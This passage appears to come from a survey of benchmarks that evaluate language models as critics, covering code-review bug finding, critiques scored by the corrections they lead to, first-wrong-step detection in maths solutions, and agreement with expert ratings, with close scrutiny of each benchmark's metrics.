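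That figure may be a little high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Where both reached a decision, they agreed 93% of the time, but in all nine disagreements the panel confirmed a finding that the researcher rejected. The researcher was unsure about another 43 findings, and the panel confirmed 35 of those. Of the findings the researcher could decide, 75% were real bugs.

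They count as errors because the reference set leaves out bugs that maintainers will fix after July 2026, as well as those they will never fix. Imagine a perfect finder that reports exactly the bugs that maintainers will fix within ten years. Every report is right, but only the bugs fixed in the first 18 months are on the list, so

highest possible precision = 2,457 / number of bugs fixed within ten years.

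To estimate the number of future fixes, Paina and colleagues fitted three curves to the timing of past fixes. They measured time in bug-fixing commits instead of days, so that a month with little bug fixing would not look like a shortage of bugs. The exponential curve assumes that every remaining bug is equally likely to disappear with each such commit. The Weibull curve lets that chance rise or fall over time, and the lognormal curve allows some bugs to survive for very long. When fitted to the first half of the fixes, the lognormal curve came closest to predicting the second half, with 1,008 bugs compared with the actual 1,049.

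| Curve | Bugs fixed within 5 years | Highest possible precision | Bugs fixed within 10 years | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5,195 | 47% | 7,197 | 34% |
| Weibull | 5,326 | 46% | 7,471 | 33% |
| Lognormal | 5,884 | 42% | 9,389 | 26% |

The 26–47% range that Paina and colleagues report depends heavily on the time limit: it runs from the lowest ten-year figure to the highest five-year one. With no limit, the curves predict from 13,030 to 747,859 fixes, which would put the ceiling anywhere from 19% down to 0.3%. A finder that also reported real bugs that nobody will ever fix would score even lower.

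Even the 26% ceiling is more than three times the best model's 8.1%, so later fixes explain only part of the gap. Within the 18 months, models were about equally likely to find bugs that maintainers fixed early and bugs they fixed late. If that also holds for later years, maintainers would fix between 7% × 7,197 / 2,457 and 7% × 9,389 / 2,457 of the findings within ten years, or 21–27%. A typical 100 findings then divide roughly as follows.

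| What becomes of the finding | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Matches a bug that maintainers fixed within 18 months | 7 |
| Real bug that maintainers would fix later, within ten years | 14–20 |
| Real bug that would stay unfixed for at least ten years | 58–64 |
| Not a bug | 15 |

With the researcher's stricter 75% figure, the last two rows would be 48–54 and 25. With either figure, the largest group is real bugs that maintainers would leave unfixed for a decade at their current pace.

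Models with similar precision against the reference set can also differ in reliability. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same precision, 6.4% and 6.7%, but the panel rejected 27% of Gemini's findings and only 5% of Sol's. So the finding that scale does not improve precision applies to matches with maintainers' fixes, and scale could still affect the rate of false alarms. For the three GPT-5.6 models at medium effort, validity rose with price, from 89% to 93% to 95%, but each model had only about 100 findings, so the differences could be due to chance.

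A test with planted flaws can also penalise correct findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used 30 pieces of work with planted errors and counted a correct report of any other flaw as a false positive.

### The bugs that models and maintainers notice

Paina and colleagues had models sort all the bugs into 33 types. The table shows five of the types where models' findings differ most from maintainers' fixes.

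| Type of bug | Share of models' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| No handling of a legal extreme value, such as an empty list | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Missing branch for a kind of input the program supports | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 1.1% | 4.5% |

For example, a calendar program that miscounts the days in a leap year has a bug of the first type. If it reads "5 March" but not "March 5", although its manual lists both, it has a bug of the third type. The leap-year bug is visible in a single line of code, but finding the date-format bug requires knowing what the program should accept and noticing that something is missing.

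Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one operating system, also made up a larger share of maintainers' fixes than of models' findings (10.8% against 4.7%), as did bugs that someone has to see on screen (3.8% against 0.7%). Paina and colleagues suspect that people come across bugs when a program fails in use or does not work as documented, while the models mostly read code.

Even within a type, models and maintainers tend to find different bugs. The bugs found by repeated runs of Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the bugs the maintainers fixed. Other models also tended to find the same reference bugs as Luna. When all nine Luna runs in a set found a bug, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when none of them did. Adding a second model therefore recovers fewer of the missed bugs than it would if models missed bugs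 independently.

Paina and colleagues argue that if maintainers lacked the time to fix the rest, the unfixed bugs would resemble the fixed ones. The difference between the two groups shows that maintainers' fixes are not a random sample of real bugs. It does not show that the unfixed bugs are unimportant, because maintainers cannot fix even a serious bug if nobody has reported it to them.

### Reviewers' comments and later fixes

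Most other tests use pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers review before merging into the project. The critic reads one change instead of a whole repository.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 code reviews that went through several rounds of comments and revisions. The reference defects are those that human reviewers raised, and a critic scores a hit when GPT-5.2-pro decides that its comment identifies one of them. About 65% of these defects concern matters such as naming, layout, documentation or missing tests rather than the program's behavior. The critic also sees the earlier discussion, so it can pick up some of the listed defects from what reviewers wrote. This probably helps explain why several models reach a precision of about 60%, far higher than in PROBE. The most common kind of false alarm,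 at 32.5%, was reporting a defect as new after the programmer had already fixed it.

A reviewer's list leaves out whatever the reviewer missed. Zheng and colleagues removed changes that later turned out to have introduced bugs, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes such changes in its test, CRBugBench. The test has 1,000 tasks from public projects. In half of them, a reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, someone reported and fixed it afterwards. The critic isn't told that there is a bug, and it ranks its findings by severity. It scores a hit if at least two of three judge models match one of its top findings, usually the top five, to the known bug.

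Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. All ten models did worse on the missed bugs, which suggests that reference sets made from reviewers' comments overrepresent bugs that are easy to spot. These scores are much higher than those in PROBE, mainly because the critic has far less code to search. GPT-5.6 Luna at very high effort averaged about 56% on this test, compared with 17.3% recall in PROBE.

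Yang and colleagues also found that critics opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and criticised something in that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every leading model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Scores fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where 22.8% of bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public projects.

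In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) also use bugs that programmers fixed later, with one known bug in each of 174 changes. They score how often the critic finds the known bug separately from what share of all its comments are useful, so that other correct findings aren't penalised. *AACR-Bench* (2026) instead enlarges the reference set by adding comments that models wrote and people confirmed. Only 11 comments came from three models at once, and many came from just one, so a set that drew on a single model would have missed a lot. But Yang and colleagues point out that the set still leaves out bugs that no model finds.

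### How the definition of a hit changes the ranking

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, June 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 reviews code better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study used 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. A finding counts as a hit if it names the right file, a compatible type of problem and a place within five lines of the listed bug. Claude Opus 4.6 decides unclear cases and can award half a hit.

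| Test | What counts as a hit | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| PROBE | A finding that shares a root cause with a bug maintainers fixed | GPT-5.6 Sol leads on recall, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on precision and F1 |
| MCR-Bench | A comment that identifies a defect reviewers raised | Claude Haiku 4.5 leads on recall and F1, DeepSeek V3.2 on precision |
| CRBugBench | A match with the known bug among the top findings | Claude Opus 5 leads, by more when more findings count |
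| Kumar and colleagues | Right file, place and type, or a judge's approval | Haiku 4.5 beats Sonnet 4.6 on F1 and loses on precision |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Any comment that identifies the one known bug | GPT-5-mini ties with GPT-5.2, but fewer of its comments are useful |

Haiku's lead comes from reporting more findings, 186 to Sonnet's 135. Its recall was higher (29.3% against 24.8%), but its precision was lower (48.6% against 55.8%). Haiku leads on F1, 0.365 to 0.343, but Sonnet would lead on F0.5, which gives precision more weight, 0.446 to 0.429. Sonnet also leads on the paper's severity-weighted F1, 0.543 to 0.485. Haiku's lead is more robust on an outside test of 50 other pull requests, where its recall was nearly twice Sonnet's (41.2% against 22.1%) and it would also lead on F0.5.

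Other parts of the study are less reliable. The best F1 fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real pull requests, and Kumar and colleagues take this as proof that planted bugs exaggerate models' ability. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a hardware-design test, also found that models miss real bugs more often than their results on artificial ones suggest. But Kumar and colleagues took their real bugs from the lines each bug fix changed or removed. If the models reviewed those same fixes, as the paper's description suggests, they were reading changes that removed the bug, so a good reviewer would have had little to object to. Kumar and colleagues also report that pooling Haiku's findings with another model's lowered recall, which is impossible if the pool keeps everything either model found. One of the three researchers works at VibeOps, which sells a code-review tool, and all the models used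 that tool's prompt.

The size of Opus 5's lead over Sonnet 5 on CRBugBench depends on how many findings count. These are the shares of reviewer-caught bugs each model found.

| Findings that count | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| First three | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 65.7% |

Opus 5 made an average of 5.8 findings per change in these tasks and Sonnet 5 made 2.7, so Sonnet usually made no more than three. Some of that difference comes from instructions. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to be more comprehensive, its average rose from 2.7 findings to 3.9, and its score on the first five rose from 65.6% to 71.3%. CRBugBench does not measure precision, so we don't know how many of the extra findings were false. On bugs that reviewers had let through, Opus 5 also led on the first finding alone,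 36.2% to 30.6%, so its advantage does not come only from making more findings.

CR-Bench-v2 reports two scores, the share of known bugs found and the share of comments that are useful, which together distinguish models that look equal on one score alone. When the models could revise their reviews, GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the known bugs and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 points lower. One commercial reviewer's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The three judge models gave different scores but mostly agreed on which reviewer was better.

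Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 of seven models on MCR-Bench and the lowest score of ten on CRBugBench. Its rank differs partly because no other model was run on both tests, so it was compared with different models on each. The scoring also differs. MCR-Bench gives credit for comments on naming and layout, and for defects the critic could read about in the discussion, while CRBugBench counts only bugs the critic has to find for itself.

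## Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

Code-review tests need a list of known bugs, and the choice of list can change which critic scores highest. For problems with a single right answer, researchers don't need such a list because a computer can check the correction that follows a critique. RealCritic, a January 2025 benchmark by Tang and colleagues, scores critiques this way.

### How often a right verdict comes with a poor critique

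The team first checked how well verdicts alone measure the quality of critiques. They had Qwen2.5-72B critique attempted answers to 100 maths problems, all taken from Lin and colleagues' *CriticBench*. Graduate students in technical subjects then judged the quality of each critique.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
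| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

Of the right verdicts, 32% (26.0 / 81.3) came with a poor critique. The critic either rejected a wrong answer without finding the real error, or accepted a right answer but labeled one of its steps wrong. According to the paper's summary, scoring by verdict passes about 30% of poor critiques, but the figures in the table give 86% (26.0 / 30.1).

Scoring by verdict rejects the 14.6% of critiques graded good despite a wrong verdict, but that grade doesn't show that they were useful. When a verdict was wrong, the graders called the critique poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict, so a critique that approved every step of a wrong answer and declared the answer correct counted as good. It makes more sense to treat every critique with a wrong verdict as poor. Then only 55.3% of the critiques are good, and scoring by verdict overstates the critic's ability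 by 26 points. The 32% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, and it describes one critic in one subject.

### Self-critique, cross-critique and repeated critique

For each question *x* and answer *s*, the critic writes a critique *c* and then a correction *y*. The benchmark's formula is

score = average over all questions of 1[*y* is right], where (*c*, *y*) = critic(*x*, *s*).

The term 1[*y* is right] equals 1 if the corrected answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The critique itself affects the score only through the correction. There are three versions:

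- In self-critique, *s* is the critic's own first answer, so the natural comparison is with the accuracy of those first answers.
- In cross-critique, *s* comes from another model. Half of these answers are right, so a critic that approves everything scores 50%.
- In iterative critique, the critic works in rounds. In round *t* it also sees its earlier critiques and corrections, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, and the score depends on the new correction *y*<sub>*t*</sub>.

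In one example of self-critique, three people mow lawns together for two hours. Two of them take 48 minutes per lawn and the third takes 24. The model's first answer was 9 (2 + 2 + 5), which included only the lawns that each person finished alone. Its critique was that they share the work, so unfinished lawns count too, and its corrected answer was 10, which is right.

RealCritic has 2,093 questions from eight sets. Five cover maths, from grade school to olympiad level, and three contain multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. For cross-critique, the team chose answers that are hard to judge. When several models got a question wrong, the team used the answer from the strongest of them, which usually contains more detailed reasoning. When several got it right, the team used the answer from the weakest, which often includes muddled steps.

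### One model gained from self-critique

The table gives average accuracy over the eight sets. The fourth column averages the changes on the five maths sets.

| Model | First answers | After self-critique | Change | Change, maths only | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | −4.3 | −2.6 | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | −1.8 | +0.5 | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | −5.1 | −0.7 | 58.7% |
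| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | −2.9 | −0.2 | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | −4.6 | −1.2 | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | +3.3 | +11.6 | 65.6% |

Only o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, improved on its own first answers. The other five did worse, mostly on two of the multiple-choice sets, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. Most of them barely changed in maths.

All six models got worse on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, including o1-mini, which fell from 81.8% to 53.8% on MMLU-STEM. Tang and colleagues suggest that critique is harder in subjects that need specialist knowledge, but o1-mini had just answered most of the MMLU-STEM questions correctly, so it did not lack the knowledge. The critic's instructions describe every question as a "math problem", and some of the loss may come from models mishandling the multiple-choice format.

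The gain for o1-mini is also less reliable than it looks. Its first answers scored 68.1% on ARC, an easy science set where the other models scored 87–94%, and 20.1% on College Math, where the others scored 40–46%. Self-critique raised these scores to 87.5% and 44.1%, about where the others had started. The first scores may have been low because the grading program could not read many of the answers. Without those two sets, o1-mini's average change is −2.9 points. It still improved on the other four maths sets, for example from 81.3% to 91.4% on MATH, a set of school competition problems. So there is fair evidence that o1-mini could improve its own maths answers, but little that it could do so in other subjects.

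Repeating the critique seldom helped. LLaMA, Mistral and the maths version of Qwen got steadily worse over the rounds, while o1-mini kept its advantage. Each new round began by asking the model whether it was sure its critique was correct, and this question alone may have led some models to abandon good answers.

No published study appears to have repeated the self-critique test with the reasoning models of 2026, but there are newer results for a related skill, finding the first wrong step in someone else's solution.

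### When the critic just solves the problem again

If a critic ignores the answer it was given and solves the problem from scratch, its score measures how well it solves problems, not how well it critiques. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the critic to examine the answer step by step, stop at the first error, copy the steps before it and rewrite the rest. They also wrote a check in which a second model looks for critics that solve the problem before criticising the answer, or that point out an error and then work around it. Experts read 100 critiques and found that 98 followed the rules, so the team made the check optional.

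However, the experts could read only what the critic wrote. A reasoning model can solve the problem during its reasoning, before it writes a critique in the required format. Zhou and colleagues found that models judging an answer often solve the problem themselves, even without being told to.

Tang and colleagues measure gains in cross-critique against 50%, the score a model would get by approving every solution. All six models beat that on average. A fairer baseline would also include each model's score when it solves every problem from scratch. Only o1-mini and Mistral Large beat that score, by 6.3 and 2.1 points.

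Even this comparison is generous to the models, because on the harder sets they solve fewer than half of the problems and would do better by approving every solution. On College Math, for example, all six scored between 49% and 53% in cross-critique. Solving the problem directly and approving every solution both require no critique, yet using the better of the two on each set would have given every model a higher average than its cross-critique score. o1-mini came closest to this baseline, with 65.6% against 65.8%, followed by Mistral Large, with 61.0% against 64.8%.

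Self-critique also gives the model a second attempt. A fair test would compare it with a majority vote over multiple first answers, using the same total computation. OpenAI's 2022 study made a similar comparison for summaries and found no clear advantage for critiques.

### Separating finding from fixing

If the critic does use the answer it reads, its score still combines several skills. Let *g* be the share of the given answers that are right, and *k* the share of those that are still right after the critic's correction. Let *d* be the critic's error detection rate, and *f* the share of detected errors that it fixes. Then

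score = *gk* + (1 − *g*)*df*.

Suppose half of the answers are right and a critic leaves 90% of those intact. If it detects 80% of the errors and fixes half of those it detects, it scores 45% + 20% = 65%. It gets the same score if it detects half of the errors and fixes 80% of those, and so does a model that ignores the answers and solves 65% of the problems itself.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had already separated the two skills in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They marked the first mistake in each of 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. One solution put four words in alphabetical order but dropped "hypochlorite" from the list in the fourth step, then included it in the final answer. Because that answer was correct, a test of final answers would have missed the mistake.

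The best model, GPT-4, found the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt and also varied by task. When it reasoned about each step separately, it scored 90.7% on shuffled objects but 10.3% on logical deduction. Checking steps one by one also led models to report more mistakes in flawless solutions, probably because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

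To test only whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, Tyen and colleagues gave it the location of the mistake. PaLM 2 discarded that step, wrote a different one and continued from there. In the control condition, it restarted from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
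| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main obstacle to self-correction. Knowing a mistake's location clearly helped, but restarting from a random step produced about half of the same improvement. Even with the true location, most wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 also never received a critique, so the experiment shows how much it helps to know where to try again but doesn't test whether an explanation of the mistake would help more.

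### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test of finding errors. It has 3,400 solutions to maths problems, written by 12 open models. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three experts agreed. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the critic names the first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a flawless one.

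One problem is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, tested this rule on 30° and found that the two sides have opposite signs, so it named the third step as the error.

QwQ scored 71.5, compared with 49.3 for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of about the same size. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9. Zheng and colleagues also report that scores rise with size within a family of models. Qwen2.5 models scored 32.6 at 7 billion parameters, 52.2 at 14 billion, 49.3 at 32 billion and 61.2 at 72 billion, so the trend holds overall but not at every step.

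The experts' marks also show a weakness in scoring corrections by their final answers. Many solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong step, and the share grew as the problems got harder. The table gives this share for each of the four problem sets. It also compares o1-mini's original scores with its scores under a stricter version by Tang and colleagues, in which the critic's correction must also be right.

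| Problem set | Right answers that contain a wrong step | o1-mini, finding the step | o1-mini, finding and correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 93.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH (school competitions) | 18.8% | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% | 82.4 | 38.6 |

On olympiad problems, o1-mini could usually find where a solution first went wrong but often could not complete it correctly. Tyen and colleagues found the reverse with older models and easier puzzles. The stricter version accepts a location one step too early or too late, so its lower scores do not come from stricter matching of steps. The instructions also differed, though, and the last figure may be too low because about a third of the Omni-MATH cases are open-ended problems, according to *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and corrections are harder to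 check automatically when there is no short answer.

A critic can also identify the step that contains an error without understanding the error. In a problem about handshakes, one critic picked the same step as the experts, but its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. Requiring the correction to be right catches such cases.

### Later scores on harder solutions

*Hard2Verify* tests critics on solutions by three stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). It has 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct and properly justified. The table gives harmonic means, as in *ProcessBench*, for judging whole solutions and for finding the first wrong step.

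| Critic | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| o3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9 | 16.4 |

Every critic was much better at telling whether a solution was flawed than at identifying the first flaw. Some of this gap is expected, because picking one step out of about nine is harder than choosing between two verdicts. But the size of the gap varies a lot between models. gpt-oss-20B is slightly better than o3 at judging whole solutions but 12 points worse at finding the first wrong step.

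Weak critics failed mainly by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's two reported averages imply that it accepted about 98% of flawless solutions and found the first wrong step in only about 1% of flawed ones. The effect of size seen on *ProcessBench* also disappeared for the Qwen2.5 family, which scored 16.0 at 7 billion parameters, 18.9 at 14 billion and 16.4 at 72 billion. These models may be too weak for problems this hard. Pandit and colleagues published these results in October 2025, and there appear to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026.

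*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), a successor to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, reached a more negative conclusion. It tested whether models can find an error when they also see a correct solution. According to its title, they fail "even when allowed to peek into the solution".

A model that finds errors well in one subject may not do so in another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, report scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the grade-school part of *ProcessBench* and on 450 examples of medical reasoning. The model found the first error in 81% of flawed maths solutions and 45% of flawed medical ones, and accepted 79% of the flawless maths solutions but only 33% of the medical ones. The maths errors occurred naturally, whereas the researchers planted the medical ones, so the difference in subject may not explain the whole gap.

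Wang and colleagues argue that critics often blame the step where an error becomes visible. For example, a diagnosis may go wrong early while each later statement still sounds medically plausible. Their method also checks whether each step supports the next, then tries repairing the steps most likely to be wrong to see which repair removes the contradiction. With Qwen2.5-32B as the critic, the method raised the share of medical errors found from 18% to 40%, but acceptance of flawless reasoning fell from 99% to 71%. Part of the gain may therefore come from the critic objecting more often.

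### A critic trained on its own successful corrections

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B to be a critic, called SCRIT, using critiques the model had written itself with a correct solution for comparison. Before this training, the model also checked the correction at the end of each critique, and the team kept only the critiques that passed. Of 665,000 critiques, 51% passed, ranging from 92% for grade-school problems to 27% for olympiad problems.

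The table shows how often each critic ended with a right answer. The first column gives the score a critic would get by approving every answer. The last figure in that column comes from a separate run and is Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on first answers in RealCritic.

| Answers to criticise | Approving everything | Qwen2.5-72B | SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0% | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
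| Half right, half wrong | 50% | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B's own | 64.0% | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

Training helped most when every answer was wrong, and SCRIT nearly matched o1-mini in that setting. On Qwen's own answers, training added only 1.2 points, and SCRIT still did slightly worse than approving every answer. A difference of about a point could come from variation between runs, but there is no sign that the trained critic improved Qwen's answers.

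A critic that approves every answer would average about 38% over the three rows. The smallest version of SCRIT, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 41.7%, so if it faced the same answers, it barely beat that baseline. Scores rose more steeply with size when the critic also had to find the first wrong step, from 12.5 at 1.5 billion parameters to 29.9 at 7 billion and 45.1 at 72 billion.

The check on corrections mattered more for finding errors than for fixing them. For example, it removed critiques that approved every step except the last, which they rejected only because the final answer looked wrong. In a smaller training run without the check, SCRIT's score for finding and correcting the first wrong step fell by 3.0 points, but its average for corrections alone fell by only 0.8. A score based on the correction alone may therefore not reflect all the damage that poor critiques do.

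### Do better judgments train better models?

A critic can also supply rewards for training another model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate judgments lead to better training. Two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, learned to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. They wrote eight answers to each question, and a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentions a particular side effect. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20B. In the standard set-up, the judge took one criterion at a time, writing a critique and then a verdict of true or false.

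Zhang and colleagues changed one part of this set-up at a time. They measured the judges' accuracy against three stronger models and had another model decide whether each critique supported its verdict. A separate model graded the trained models' answers.

| Change to the judge | Effect on its judgments | Effect on the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Critiques supported verdicts less often in 7 of 8 settings, with mixed effects on accuracy | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
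| Verdict before critique | Critiques supported verdicts more often in 7 of 8 settings | Best of three options in 12 of 16 comparisons |
| All criteria at once | Less accurate in 7 of 8 settings | Better in only 6 of 16 comparisons |

Both rankings favor giving the verdict first and judging one criterion at a time. They differ on ratings, most clearly for gpt-oss-20B. Its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on them produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. In this kind of training, the model learns from differences between the scores of the eight answers, so it learns nothing from a question when all eight scores are the same. The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, however, because a rating of 7 counts as 90% right when the stronger models average 8, while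 a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

The result for verdicts that come first does not fit well with the expectation that critiques improve judgments, because a critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own inaccurate critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. Many of the differences are tiny, though, such as 0.261 against 0.260 on one medical test.

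Zhang and colleagues also used critiques without further training. A judge chose one to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight and wrote feedback, and the model revised its answer once. The average score rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. But the judge saw the criteria for a good answer before choosing what to improve, and a critic in ordinary use would not have those criteria. The gains were also measured against the original answers, so they include any improvement the models would have made by revising without feedback.

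## Agreement with expert ratings: everyday tasks and philosophical arguments

A program can check a corrected maths answer but not a revised translation or an objection to a theory of free will. For these, researchers ask people to rate the answers or the critiques, then measure how closely a model's ratings match theirs.

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest early tests of this kind. Its nine tasks are summarising, translating, answering questions, general chat, responding safely to harmful requests, two forms of mathematics, and coding with and without the results of running the code. The models had to critique an answer, choose the better of two answers, correct an answer, and rate another model's critique. The 35 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

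### GPT-4 as judge, with a reference critique

For each task, Lan and colleagues took about 100 inputs from existing datasets and collected answers of low, medium and high quality. GPT-4-turbo drafted a critique of each answer, and human experts revised the draft. GPT-4 then scored other models' critiques from 1 to 10 against the revised version, whose score was fixed at 8.

To test GPT-4-turbo as a judge, three experts also rated a set of critiques. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree; here, 100 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4-turbo's ratings reached 66.2 with the reference critique and 47.3 without it, compared with an average of 79.0 for people. With references, it came closer to people when rating corrections (82.1 against 87.0) and comparisons (70.3 against 76.6). A model is therefore a much weaker judge of critiques without a reference,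 even if it is the best one available.

GPT-4-turbo's critiques scored 7.84, almost level with the references, while the next-best model in the main results scored 6.03. The grading probably favoured GPT-4-turbo, because GPT-4 compared its critiques with references that were themselves edited drafts by a GPT-4 model. GPT-4-turbo's lead was much smaller when models were tested on how well their scores for the answers matched people's scores (third column).

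| Model | Quality of critiques (1–10) | Match with people's scores for answers | Right choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 63.5 | 57.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.21 | 51.4 | 40.7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.03 | 58.6 | 44.7% |
| InternLM2-7B | 5.20 | 49.1 | 23.8% |
| Qwen-72B | 5.57 | 42.6 | 44.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 4.81 | 14.3 | 15.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 4.05 | −8.1 | 5.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.12 | 32.8 | 21.1% |
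| Llama-2-13B | 3.70 | 30.6 | 22.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.44 | 20.8 | 5.3% |

In the last column, a choice is right only if the model picks the better answer in both orders. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score 0%. Several models scored below 25%, so they probably chose largely by position.

Larger models wrote better critiques than smaller ones in the same family, but size did not reliably predict quality across families. InternLM2-7B wrote better critiques than Llama-2-70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Size also had little effect on how well models rated other critiques. Llama-2-13B's ratings matched people's slightly better than Llama-2-70B's did (31.0 against 28.3), and InternLM2-20B's barely matched them (4.0).

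Lan and colleagues report that 13-billion-parameter models trained for critique significantly outperform Llama-2-70B, but their figures don't clearly support this. Auto-J's critiques scored 4.21, while UltraCM's and Llama-2-70B's both scored 4.12. A third model of this kind scored 3.31, below the ordinary Llama-2-13B. Auto-J and UltraCM had both beaten GPT-3.5 at judging answers right or wrong in Lin and colleagues' test. In Lan and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5's critiques scored a full point higher than those of either model, so the ranking depends on whether the test scores verdicts or written critiques.

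### Subtle errors and hard subjects

Better answers were harder to critique, and Zhou and colleagues found the same for verdicts. Annotators classed the errors as obvious, complex (hard to correct), or subtle (hard to notice).

| Quality of the answer | Obvious errors | Complex errors | Subtle errors | Average score of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75% | 16% | 9% | 5.14 |
| Medium | 29% | 46% | 25% | 4.76 |
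| High | 20% | 32% | 48% | 4.66 |

The subject affected the critiques' scores more than the quality of the answer did. Critiques averaged 4.92 on the five language tasks and 3.19 on mathematics and code, with the lowest score, 2.77, for code presented without the results of running it. But models were better at rating other critiques on mathematics and code, where the average model's ratings had a weak relationship with people's (23.1), compared with almost none on the language tasks (3.1). This may be because a critique of a calculation, though hard to write, is often clearly right or wrong.

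Models also had to correct answers using different critiques. On mathematics and code, the average model produced a correct answer 43.7% of the time with a human-checked critique, 13.0% with its own critique and 14.4% with none. On the language tasks, a model's own critique raised the average score from 5.16 to 5.48, while a human-checked one raised it to 7.12. Part of the large gain on mathematics and code may exist because GPT-4-turbo saw the right answers when it drafted the checked critiques and could have revealed them.

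### Critiques of philosophical positions

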